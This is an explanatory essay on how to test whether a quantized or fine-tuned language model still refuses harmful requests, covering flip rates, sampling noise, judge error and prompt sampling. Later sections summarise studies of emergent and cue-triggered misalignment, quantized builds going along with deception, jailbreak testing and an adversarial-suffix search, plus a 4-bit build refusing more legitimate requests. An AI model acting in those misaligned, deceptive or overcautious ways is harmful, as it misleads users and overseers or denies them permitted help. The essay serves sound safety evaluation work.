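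Kübler and colleagues at Amazon reply that flips also occur when nobody has changed the model. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions, then ran it again in four ways that should in theory make no difference, such as repeating the same command or using different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers flipped. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Sometimes this is enough to change a word and then everything after it. None of the four runs showed a significant loss of accuracy.

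Their best evidence is a comparison of two modified builds of the same model. One stored the weights at 8 bits and did most of its arithmetic at that precision too. The other kept the original weights but compressed the model's working memory to 8 bits. Their flip rates were almost the same, at 8.7% and 9.0%, so anyone judging by flip rate alone would have treated them alike. But the first build had 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains, which left its accuracy practically unchanged, while the second had 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, which lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided toward losses would occur less than once in 50,000 trials.

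Kübler and colleagues also report that their method can detect a loss as small as 0.3%. They base this on compressing the working memory of a model with 70 billion weights, which produced 453 losses and 395 gains on 20,282 questions. They have three ways of combining results from several benchmarks, and they flag a build if any of the three p-values is below 5%. Here the values were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. These are one-sided, and a two-sided version of the first would be just above 5%. The abstract says that such losses can be "confidently attributed" to real damage, which is too strong for this result. The method is sound, but by the formula above, it would need over 30,000 questions to detect a loss this small 80% of the time.

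Kübler and colleagues are right about how to tell whether a build has become worse. A flip rate of 9% can occur with or without real damage, so the evidence to look at is whether losses outnumber gains. Dutta and colleagues ask a slightly different question, whether the new build will do what the old one did on a particular request, and flips do matter for that. If a copy began to explain how to attack a power station and stopped explaining how to pick a lock, its refusal rate would stay the same, but few people would say the two changes cancel out. It therefore makes sense to report both the flip rate and the balance of losses and gains, as Singh recommends. A flip rate is also more informative when there is something to compare it with.

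### Kaya's null builds

Kaya tested null builds, which are variants that should behave like the original, alongside the 4-bit builds. If a null build's labels change on a tenth of the prompts, harmless disturbance can produce roughly that much change, so a similar amount in the 4-bit build is not evidence of damage.

The study covers three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights, and Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting each model's data. This practice, called preregistration, prevents a researcher from choosing whichever test gives an interesting answer. Kaya's record is a set of dated entries in a private repository, available on request, rather than a deposit with a public registry, so readers have to take it partly on trust.

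Kaya tested the builds in two settings. In the first, every build had to continue from the same fixed opening to its reply on 562 harmful requests, which tests how well refusal holds up when the model can't choose how to begin. In the second, the builds replied freely to 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to talk a model out of refusing. A model judged the replies, and Kaya also labelled some of the fixed-opening ones by hand. For the one model that changed significantly in that setting, the hand labels showed a shift in the same direction. In the table, a positive shift means the build helped with harmful requests more often than the original did, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

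| Model | 8-bit null, fixed opening: flips and shift | 4-bit, fixed opening: flips and shift | 4-bit, free reply: shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6%, +0.7 points | 18.0%, +6.2 points [+2.8, +9.8] | −2.3 points [−6.5, +2.0] |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1%, −1.2 points | 18.5%, 0.0 points | −10.3 points [−14.0, −6.2] |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0%, −1.2 points | 8.0%, −1.6 points | +3.8 points [+0.2, +7.5] |

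The 8-bit builds predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, and none of their shifts in the table differs significantly from zero. Yet labels changed on 3 to 10% of prompts, and most replies differed in wording. Kaya generated 100 replies a second time from the same weights in each of two models, and every one was identical, so randomness in the software did not cause the changes. Kaya's explanation is that many replies in this setting are close to the line between refusing and helping, so a tiny disturbance can push them over it in either direction.

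The 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same number of flips with the fixed opening, 101 and 104. Llama's flips split evenly, 52 in each direction, and its 90% interval ran from −3 to +3 points. This was within Kaya's 5-point margin, so Llama's 4-bit build counts as equivalent to the original in this setting. Of Qwen's flips, 68 were towards helping and 33 towards refusing, a difference that is significant even after correcting for the number of tests.

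With free replies, Llama was the model that changed. The original and the 4-bit build both helped with 126 of the 400 jailbreak prompts, and neither helped with 207. The original alone helped with 54, and the 4-bit build alone helped with 13. A fair coin tossed 67 times would give a split that uneven less than once in a million attempts. The 8-bit build shifted by only −1.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

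The modified model helped with fewer jailbreaks, but it also refused more legitimate requests written in the same style (15.2%, up from 9.5%). Kaya did not plan this second comparison in advance or correct it for the number of tests, so it is weaker evidence. It does suggest that the model had become more likely to refuse requests written in that style without getting better at recognising harm.

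Kaya first noticed the Llama effect on a separate set of 200 prompts, where the shift was −14.5 points. Qwen3-4B shifted by +10.0 points on the same set, which also looked convincing. On the 400 new prompts, the shifts shrank to −10.3 for Llama and +3.8 for Qwen3-4B, and the Qwen3-4B shift was no longer significant after correction. Effects noticed in a first look tend to shrink on new prompts because they stood out partly by chance. If the developer finds something alarming in her first few prompts, she should check it on new ones before she announces it.

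### Was it the rounding or just the disturbance?

Perhaps any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would have made Qwen more willing to help and Llama less willing. To test this, Kaya took the rounding error, which is the difference between each rounded weight and the original, and built models with altered versions of it. Kaya reversed the sign of the error in one model, shuffled the error within small groups of weights in three, and replaced it with random noise of the same overall size in another three.

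The six random versions had almost no effect on average, +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. The real error's effect was 5.8 points [3.0, 8.7] above this average in Qwen and 9.1 points [5.9, 12.3] below it in Llama. Reversing the error reversed the estimated shifts, to −3.0 and +3.7 points, though neither was significant by itself. Doubling the error gave shifts of +10.7 and −17.8 points, and halving it gave +2.7 and −5.8. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift comes from the particular rounding error rather than a general weakness in the model.

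This is fairly convincing for Qwen. The case is weaker for Llama, because its average of −1.1 includes large effects in opposite directions. One noise version shifted refusals by +6.5 points, and the three shuffled versions averaged −4.8, nearly half of the real shift. Kaya acknowledges this, and also that six random versions are few. But they do show that a random disturbance of this size can move a model's refusals by several points in either direction, so an average near zero should do little to reassure someone who has to release one particular build.

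Other 4-bit methods gave different results. AWQ, which stores weights at the same size as Kaya's main 4-bit format but rounds them differently, reproduced Qwen's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from llama.cpp, changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's without a significant shift in either. However, Llama's estimated shift under Q4_K_M was +2.5 points, and the 90% interval would reach about +5.3, so even 400 prompts fall just short of showing, by the equivalence rule, that nothing important changed.

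Kaya warns against generalising from three small models, particularly when the two that changed went in opposite directions. But the results are enough to show that knowing a model is "4-bit" doesn't predict what happens to its refusals. The developer can't rely on somebody else's test of a different 4-bit copy, even one made from the same original, and has to compare her own file with the model she started from.

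## Why one labelled answer is an unreliable measurement

The developer's third assumption was that the model would refuse the same requests again on another try, and that she had labelled each refusal correctly. Both parts are unreliable. A model can refuse a request on one try and help with it on the next, and people and programs that label replies make mistakes, often more in one direction than the other.

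### Temperature and seeds

To choose each token of a reply, a model scores every token in its vocabulary. The software divides these scores by a number called the temperature, turns the results into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly. Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and "Sure" has a probability of 10% at temperature 1. That probability falls to about 4% at temperature 0.7 and just over 1% at 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the reply always begins with "Sorry". The first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses, so a single unlikely draw can change the label.

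A formula generates the random draws from a starting number called the seed. The same seed produces the same draws, but a different seed may produce a different answer from the same file.

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so it should give the same reply every time, but on a shared server it often doesn't. Rounding, which explained the flips in the reruns by Kübler and colleagues, is only part of the reason. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a chip repeating the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result. But a server processes requests together in batches that vary, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change how the software splits up its sums. The rounding then differs slightly, and if two tokens are almost tied, the model may choose the other one. Setting a seed doesn't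 help, because it controls only the random draws.

Someone who runs a model at home, one request at a time, may never see this. Kaya's repeated greedy replies, for instance, were all identical.

### How often the label changes

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much these settings affect refusals. The study gave four open models of 7 to 12 billion weights 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, another standard collection. Each model answered every request at four temperatures with five seeds each, giving 20 replies per request from each model and 70,080 in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, labelled each reply as refusing, partly helping or helping. The table shows the share of requests whose replies received more than one label.

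| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The range of 18 to 28% overstates how unstable refusals are. It counts a request as changed if just one reply in 20 gets a different label, and many of the changes are between refusing and partly helping. The average over the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as helping.

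For someone who tests each request once, it is more useful to know how often a single run gives the usual answer. Larsen calculated this for Llama 3.1 8B only, with a different judge, by comparing each run with the majority label of the five runs at the same temperature. Single runs matched the majority 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Each run counted towards the majority it was compared with, so a new run would probably match a little less often.

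Requests about copyrighted material were by far the least stable. For 89% of the 112 requests, no single label applied to 16 or more of the 20 replies. The same was true of 22% of hacking requests and 20% of misinformation requests, but none of the 15 self-harm requests. Larsen suggests that models' replies vary more when it is unclear what counts as harm. This seems plausible, since few people would consider a request for song lyrics as harmful as a request for bomb-making instructions.

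The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, and the percentages for copyright, hacking and misinformation work out to 132 unstable requests, but the highest overall rate in the paper works out to only about 125. Some requests may have been counted in two groups. Even so, about a fifth of the hacking requests, which are the closest to our developer's prompts, were unstable.

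### What unstable answers do to a test

The 26% bound from ten clean refusals still holds when the model's answers are random. If she draws ten requests at random and samples one reply to each, the failure rate is an average over both requests and seeds, and the same formula applies. But she can't conclude that her copy refuses those ten requests. A model that helps with a particular request one time in five will pass a single try 80% of the time and five tries in a row 33% of the time.

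Repeating the test solves only part of this problem. Running ten requests ten times each gives 100 replies, which are good evidence of how reliably the modified model refuses those ten requests but almost no evidence of how it handles others. Repetition therefore can't replace testing 100 different requests.

Instability also makes it harder to attribute a flip to the modification. Kaya ran the fixed-opening test with random sampling as well as greedy decoding. With sampling, two runs of the same unmodified model disagreed on 15.1% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. A run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build disagreed on 18.1% for Qwen and 19.4% for Llama, and neither increase is distinguishable from zero. Most of the flips found by comparing one sampled reply from each build would therefore have happened without quantization.

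Modifying a model can also change how consistent its answers are from run to run. Over three sampled runs, Llama's 4-bit build was about as consistent as the original, but Qwen's was measurably less consistent. It refused less often, and less reliably when given the same request.

### A claim about a file and a claim about a method

Fine-tuning adds another source of chance, because training also uses a seed, which affects, for example, the order in which the model sees the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two ordinary collections of instructions and answers from which earlier researchers had removed anything related to safety. They trained each combination with five seeds and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. Including a further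 experiment, in which Llama learned from its own answers, they produced 150 modified models. They tested these on the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench. A model's harmfulness score is the share of requests it fulfilled.

In the most extreme case, Llama trained for four passes through one of the collections scored 0.73 with one training seed and 0.82 with another, with the same data and other settings. On 440 requests, that is a difference of about 40 harmful answers. The training seed may not explain the whole difference, because the replies were sampled at temperature 0.7, which adds random variation of its own. Fraser and colleagues also ran single models five times and found enough variation to affect what a researcher might conclude. One fine-tuned Llama, asked to insult Asian students, scolded the user in one run and wrote racist abuse in another.

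Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful than the originals in every combination of model and data, and with every seed, so this noise did not hide the main effect. But the noise could easily have reversed a smaller finding. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over the five seeds overlapped heavily. Fraser and colleagues warn that a researcher with only one model might have concluded the opposite.

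The testing a claim needs therefore depends on what the claim is about. "Fine-tuning on these letters doesn't harm refusals" is about a method, so it needs several models trained with different seeds, because a single model could keep its refusals by chance. Testing "This file refuses as often as the original" doesn't require training more models, but it does require several runs of that file if people will use it with random sampling. Reusing the same training seed wouldn't make one model enough to judge the method, or even guarantee the same model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites earlier findings that numerical differences during training can cause about as much variation as a new seed.

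Our developer quantized her model by rounding, which involves no training seed, and her claim is about the file she uploaded. She can therefore ignore other builds, but she can't say that 4-bit copies are safe in general.

### Three kinds of judge

All the studies above depend on a judge to label the replies. The simplest kind, keyword matching, counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains a phrase from a list. It can count a reply as a refusal when the model apologises but then explains exactly how to do what the user asked, and it can miss a refusal when the model changes the subject without using a listed phrase.

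*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how large the error can be. The researchers asked a model the same harmful requests repeatedly and counted a request as a successful attack if any of the replies passed the check. The success rate was 100% with a search for refusal phrases, 50% with a language model as judge, and 42% in an informal reading by hand. Repeating the requests makes keyword matching look especially bad here, because one oddly worded refusal among many replies is enough to count as a success.

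A language model can read the whole reply, but it needs instructions about what counts as a refusal, and two models may apply the same instructions differently. Larsen had two models label the same 35,005 replies with the same instructions. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 87% of them as refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 80%. If the developer used one of these models to label replies from the original and the other to label replies from her copy, she could find a shift of nearly 7 percentage points in the refusal rate even if the original and the copy were identical.

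*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several widely used safety judges with more than 6,000 human labels and concludes that they perform on average only slightly better than chance. However, the sample consisted only of replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, many of them produced by elaborate attacks, so it left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. A judge should do considerably better than chance on our developer's plainly worded requests, but the study is a good reason to check a judge before trusting it on jailbreaks.

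Human labels are usually the standard for checking other labels, but human labellers also need a definition of harm. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was willing to help, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. Fraser and colleagues ask whether incomplete attack code is a real-world harm. Willingness and real-world harm are both reasonable things to measure, but they would give different failure rates for the same replies. A developer who labels her own model's replies may also be biased towards calling them refusals, because she would like them to be.

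### Correcting for the judge's errors

If we know how often a judge errs, we can correct for it. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it labels as failures, and its specificity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. The judge reports a failure either because it caught a real one or because it misread a refusal, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

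Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. In 1,000 replies there are 20 failures, of which the judge catches 16. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 refusals, or 49 replies. The judge therefore reports 65 failures, or 6.5%, and about three quarters of them are false alarms. Putting 6.5% into the formula gives 0.015/0.75, which is the true rate of 2%.

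The judge here mislabels a larger share of failures than of refusals, but it still overstates the failure rate because refusals far outnumber failures. With these error rates, it would overstate any failure rate below 20% and understate any above 20%.

In practice, researchers have to estimate a judge's error rates by comparing its labels with hand labels on a sample of replies. When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the judge got 95 of 100 hand-labelled refusals right, the exact 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 89% to 98%. At the bottom of that range the corrected failure rate would be negative, which Lee and colleagues would report as zero, and at the top it would be about 6%. Estimating the corrected rate to within one point either way would take around 3,000 hand-labelled refusals, even if everything else were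 known perfectly. Reading the 65 replies that the judge flagged would be much less work, but it would not find the four failures the judge missed.

The correction also applies when the developer reads the answers herself. Suppose she never mistakes a refusal for help but recognises only 80% of real failures, perhaps because she skims. After ten apparent refusals, the upper bound on her copy's failure rate is then 32% rather than 26%.

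### When the modification changes the judge's errors

Using the same judge for both builds cancels its errors only partly, and only if the judge has the same error rates on both. Then the observed shift equals the true shift multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.75 in the example. A real rise of 4 points in the failure rate would appear as a rise of 3 points, so the judge would understate the change but get its direction right.

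A modification can also change how replies are written, and therefore how often the judge mislabels them. Suppose both builds fail on 2% of requests, but the copy's refusals are longer and more hedged, and the judge's specificity on them falls from 95% to 90%. The observed failure rate is then 6.5% for the original and 11.4% for the copy. With enough prompts, this difference would be statistically significant even though it came entirely from the judge's errors.

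Evidence suggests that judges label some models' replies more consistently than others'. Larsen compared the labels that Claude, the judge, gave to replies that were identical word for word. The labels differed for 0.4% of such pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B, so the judge alone would make Qwen look less stable than Llama.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a more extreme example, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much less accurate at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but with this formula it gave an interval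 more than 100 points wide. These were two unrelated models answering exam questions. A 4-bit copy will usually write much more like its original than Gemma writes like Qwen, but the developer can't tell whether that is true of her copy's refusals without labelling some replies from both builds by hand.

In the fixed-opening test of Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya labelled replies from both the original and the 4-bit build. Across the two builds, the judge rated 21.1% of replies as harmful, while Kaya rated 38.3% as harmful. Kaya agreed with 86 to 92% of the judge's harmful verdicts, so the judge identified only about half of the replies that Kaya considered harmful.

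Much of the disagreement was about unfinished replies. Kaya stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached that limit. Many opened with something like a refusal, then broke off at about the point where they began to help. The judge tended to count a reply only if it contained the harmful content, while Kaya also counted one that had clearly started to deliver it. They disagreed on 27.9% of the cut-off replies and 12.9% of the others.

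The main result, a shift of 6.2 points towards helping by the judge's labels, becomes 19.4 points by Kaya's labels, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The difference between these estimates doesn't prove that the judge's error rates differed between the builds. If we apply the same error rates, implied by Kaya's figures, to both builds, the judge's 6.2 points become roughly 14, which is well inside the interval.

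The hand labels also have weaknesses. Kaya was the only labeller and saw the two replies to each request side by side, though in random order and without knowing which build wrote which. Kaya labelled every pair on which the judge had split, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge saw no harm in either reply, so each of those 25 represents about 16 requests. Largely for that reason, the interval is too wide to show whether the increase was modest or very large.

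### Does greedy decoding solve the problem?

The developer could set the temperature to 0. On her own machine this should give the same replies every time, which removes one source of noise from a comparison. Larsen's 98.7% suggests that one greedy run per request is nearly as good as five. Servers can also give repeatable replies, even with random sampling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that does this for a given seed, though it runs about 34% slower on average.

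A repeatable answer can still be fragile. If "Sorry" has a probability of 50.1% and "Sure" has 49.9%, greedy decoding will choose "Sorry" every time, so the label will look stable even though a slight shift in the probabilities could change it. Kaya's 8-bit null builds changed some labels even with greedy decoding. A small edit to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) might do the same.

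Greedy decoding also tests a setting that many users won't choose. Chat programs commonly sample their replies, and anyone who downloads the file can change the temperature. Angell and colleagues got harmful replies to far more requests by sampling 10,000 times than by greedy decoding. Very few users will try anything 10,000 times, but a greedy test doesn't show what happens even on the second or third try. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing a model at all the settings available to its users. A developer should at least test the file at the default temperature she plans to ship it with, such as 0.7.

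## Which requests the test prompts stand for

The developer wrote her ten test requests herself, though so far we have treated them as a random sample of all the harmful requests her copy will receive. Her fourth assumption was that this difference doesn't matter, because the ten represent whatever users will send. But a refusal rate always describes a particular population of requests, and the same model can have a different rate for each population.

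### The same model with different refusal rates

Suppose a model refuses 99% of blatantly harmful requests and 70% of borderline ones. If one harmful request in ten is borderline, its overall refusal rate is 96%. If half are borderline, the rate for the same model is about 85%. Suppose quantization then lowers the borderline refusal rate from 70% to 50%. The overall rate falls by 2 points in the first mix and by 10 in the second, while a test made up only of blatant requests shows no change.

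The calculations in the previous sections assume that the test prompts were drawn from a defined population of requests. That population could be a log of what users have typed, a published list such as AdvBench, or everything that a written recipe for generating requests would produce. A rate measured on AdvBench describes requests like AdvBench's, which may not be much like those of real users. The developer made up her ten requests without defining a population, so her 26% bound strictly covers only the requests she would come up with if she did it again.

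Her claim also covers legitimate requests, but she didn't test any. A test like hers would have shown only improvement in Kaya's 4-bit Llama, which helped with fewer jailbreaks but also refused more legitimate requests.

### Prompts that people tend to choose

Someone inventing a harmful request will probably think of a blatant one first. Companies presumably train their models hardest on such requests, so a small change is least likely to show there. Larsen found that the stability of refusals varied widely between kinds of request, which suggests that the choice of topic matters too.

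A prompt also stops being a fair test once somebody has used it to make the change. If the copy had helped with the developer's seventh request, she might have adjusted a setting until it refused. She would then know only that the new setting works for that request. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath measured how large this effect can be in *Jagged Robustness* (2026). They used 24 harmful requests to search for added text that would make a 4-bit build help where the original refused. The text they found widened the gap between the two builds by 29 points on those 24 requests, but by only 5 points on 426 others from the same benchmark.

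### A hundred prompts that are worth eighteen

After learning that ten prompts are too few, the developer might ask a language model to reword each one in ten ways. The resulting hundred prompts would give her much less evidence than a hundred different requests, because if her copy refuses one request to write a keylogger (a program that secretly records what someone types), it will probably refuse the other nine versions too.

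Let n be the number of prompts, m the number of paraphrases per topic, and r the correlation between the labels of two paraphrases of the same topic. If r is 0, one label tells her nothing about the next, and if r is 1, all the paraphrases of a topic get the same label. Correlation makes the variance of the average 1 + (m − 1)r times larger than it would be for independent prompts, so the test is only as precise as one with

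n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent prompts. This is the effective sample size. For ten topics with ten paraphrases each and r = 0.5, it is 100/5.5, or about 18. If her copy refused all hundred, the upper bound on its failure rate would be roughly 15%, not 3%.

She needs new topics, because more paraphrases would hardly help. A hundred paraphrases per topic would give her a thousand prompts, but only as much information as just under 20 independent ones. At this correlation, no number of paraphrases could take ten topics past 20.

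She has to estimate r from the labels, not the prompts, and she can't do that if every label is "refusal". When she compares two builds, the relevant r describes whether flips occur together, and its value could be quite different. Published benchmarks have the same problem in a milder form. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests in 44 categories, an average of ten per category. They aren't paraphrases, so their correlation should be well below 0.5, but even a correlation of 0.1 would make the 440 requests equivalent to about 230 independent ones.

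### One fine-tuned model, two verdicts

Published benchmarks can also give conflicting results on whether a modification made a model safer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, combined 1,840 harmful prompts: 440 from SORRY-Bench, 700 from the evaluation set of BeaverTails (a large collection of harmful questions), 500 from another part of BeaverTails, chosen because the user clearly meant harm, and 200 from XSTest. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets, with four training settings each, and tested a copy after each of five passes through the data. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, classified the replies.

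One of the datasets was GSM8k, a collection of school maths problems. After Llama 3.1 8B had trained on it, its share of harmful replies on SORRY-Bench, averaged over the training settings, was well below the original model's, but its share on the 500 clearly malicious BeaverTails prompts was higher. A researcher who used only SORRY-Bench would have reported that the maths problems made Llama safer, and one who used only the BeaverTails prompts would have reported the opposite. Each could be right about the prompts they used, so a claim that the model became safer needs to name those prompts.

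Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a different problem in models they had trained on multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. Some of these models answered nearly everything with one letter or one word, even a request for help with a crime. Such replies help nobody, but Llama Guard labelled many of them unsafe. The version of Qwen3-8B that scored best on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, had an apparent rate of harmful replies of 35.8%, compared with 6.8% for the original. The researchers attribute such increases largely to incoherent replies that Llama Guard misclassified.

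The researchers advise checking whether replies are coherent before believing a safety score. They also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the model's new task. This seems sensible, because someone who deploys a model to answer multiple-choice questions will mostly send it multiple-choice questions, which a list of open-ended requests doesn't represent. The study was limited to English prompts, small models, and one family of fine-tuning methods.

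### Safeguards and skills that move separately

Quantization can also affect some behaviours and not others. Agnihotri and colleagues compared INT8, INT4 and AWQ builds of Qwen3-4B with the original on 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks, using a language model as judge. INT8 and INT4 are plain 8-bit and 4-bit formats, and AWQ is the alternative rounding method that Kaya also tried.

| Behaviour (benchmark) | Original | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
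|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows precise instructions (InFoBench) | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Answers everyday requests well (WildChat) | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
| Goes along with deception (DeceptionBench) | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Helps with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

The result of any one test would not have predicted the results of the others. The AWQ build refused more harmful requests than the original but was the worst at following instructions. The INT4 build followed instructions almost as well as the original but went along with deception 11 points more often.

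Many of these differences may be noise. The researchers acknowledge that they ran each test with one seed and give no confidence intervals. If we treat the runs as separate samples of 300, the 11-point rise in deception is too large to be chance, but the 4.3-point rise on SORRY-Bench could be. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that quantization does more damage to subtle judgements, since DeceptionBench is often morally grey and SORRY-Bench mostly isn't. This is plausible, and it would mean that tests with blatant requests miss some of the damage, but the gap between the two rises is also small enough to be chance. When the researchers used a different judge on 426 SORRY-Bench prompts, the INT4 build helped 8.2 points more often than the original, which is close to the 11-point rise in deception.

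The 24 prompts set aside for the search gave the opposite result. The original model helped with eight of them and the INT4 build with seven. Someone who tested only those 24 would have concluded that quantization made the model very slightly safer.

The format of a test can hide damage to a model. At INT4, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 3 points higher on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, but the share of programming tasks it solved fell from 41% to 9%. Its rate of helping with SORRY-Bench requests rose from 57% to 78%, but the researchers counted 42% of its replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive, up from 3%. Some of that apparent help was probably gibberish, as with the one-letter replies.

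### Changes far from the thing that changed

Test prompts that thoroughly cover the subject of a modification can still miss changes elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave alarming answers, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice.

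One control dataset contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset produced the effect on the standard questions, so Betley and colleagues suspected that the model learned from the assistant's apparent malice, which the second control removes.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the wording of the questions brought coding to mind. But the 20% came from eight questions that the original team had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. Hand-picked questions can show that an effect exists, but they can badly exaggerate how common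 it is. Our developer's questions probably understate it instead.

Later researchers have confirmed the effect but disagree about how widespread it is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They also found that it appeared late in training, so stopping early usually prevented it with little harm to performance on the coding task. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports lower alignment scores in two Qwen models of over 200 billion weights, as well as in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

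Size can't be the full explanation, though. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that one of the strongest effects in the original study was in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) reports 29.5% misaligned answers from gpt-oss-20b after training on the same insecure code, although Schreiber and Goldstein found no effect in the models they tested from that family. These two results may not conflict, because Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 unfinished sentences instead of Betley's questions, a different judge, and a stricter definition, under which a model had to do significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code.

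*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models trained on unusual but harmless preferences, such as odd tastes in art, that gave misaligned answers 5 to 6% of the time by the usual scoring. Without a control for comparison, a rate of 5% after training on bad data is weak evidence that the badness of the data caused it. The overall rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour have changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with nearly equal overall rates could differ greatly in which kinds they showed.

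Misbehaviour that appears only after a cue is the most worrying result for anyone testing with a short list of prompts. The original study had one such case, called "Evil Numbers". Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models of 8 to 14 billion weights on harmful medical advice, and ended every training question with the same formatting instruction. On Betley's eight questions, the models gave misaligned answers at most 1% of the time without the instruction and 12 to 23% of the time with it.

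Training data can create a cue for misaligned answers even if nobody plants one on purpose. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. In another experiment, the training data was 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the share rose to 22.3% when the researchers used the system prompt to request the answer as a piece of Python text.

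These experiments all involve training on bad examples, so they don't suggest that rounding a model's weights will make it praise Nazis. But someone who fine-tunes a model on data they haven't read closely and then tries ten security prompts could easily miss this kind of behavior.

### Ordinary users and attackers

All the rates so far are averages over requests. Averages are the right measure of what ordinary users will get, but attackers try many requests, keep the one that works and may share it. If a model helps with one harmful request in a million, its average rate of harmful help is very low, but anyone who has found that request can use it repeatedly.

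No fixed set of prompts can put an upper limit on what an attacker might achieve. For any list, however long, a model could refuse everything on it, and so get a perfect score, but help with everything else. A fresh random sample of requests would expose this model at once, because it fails so often. But a random sample can only put an upper limit on how common failures could be, and an attacker needs just one. With Saxena's models, one added sentence can be the only difference between a clean test and a bad failure.

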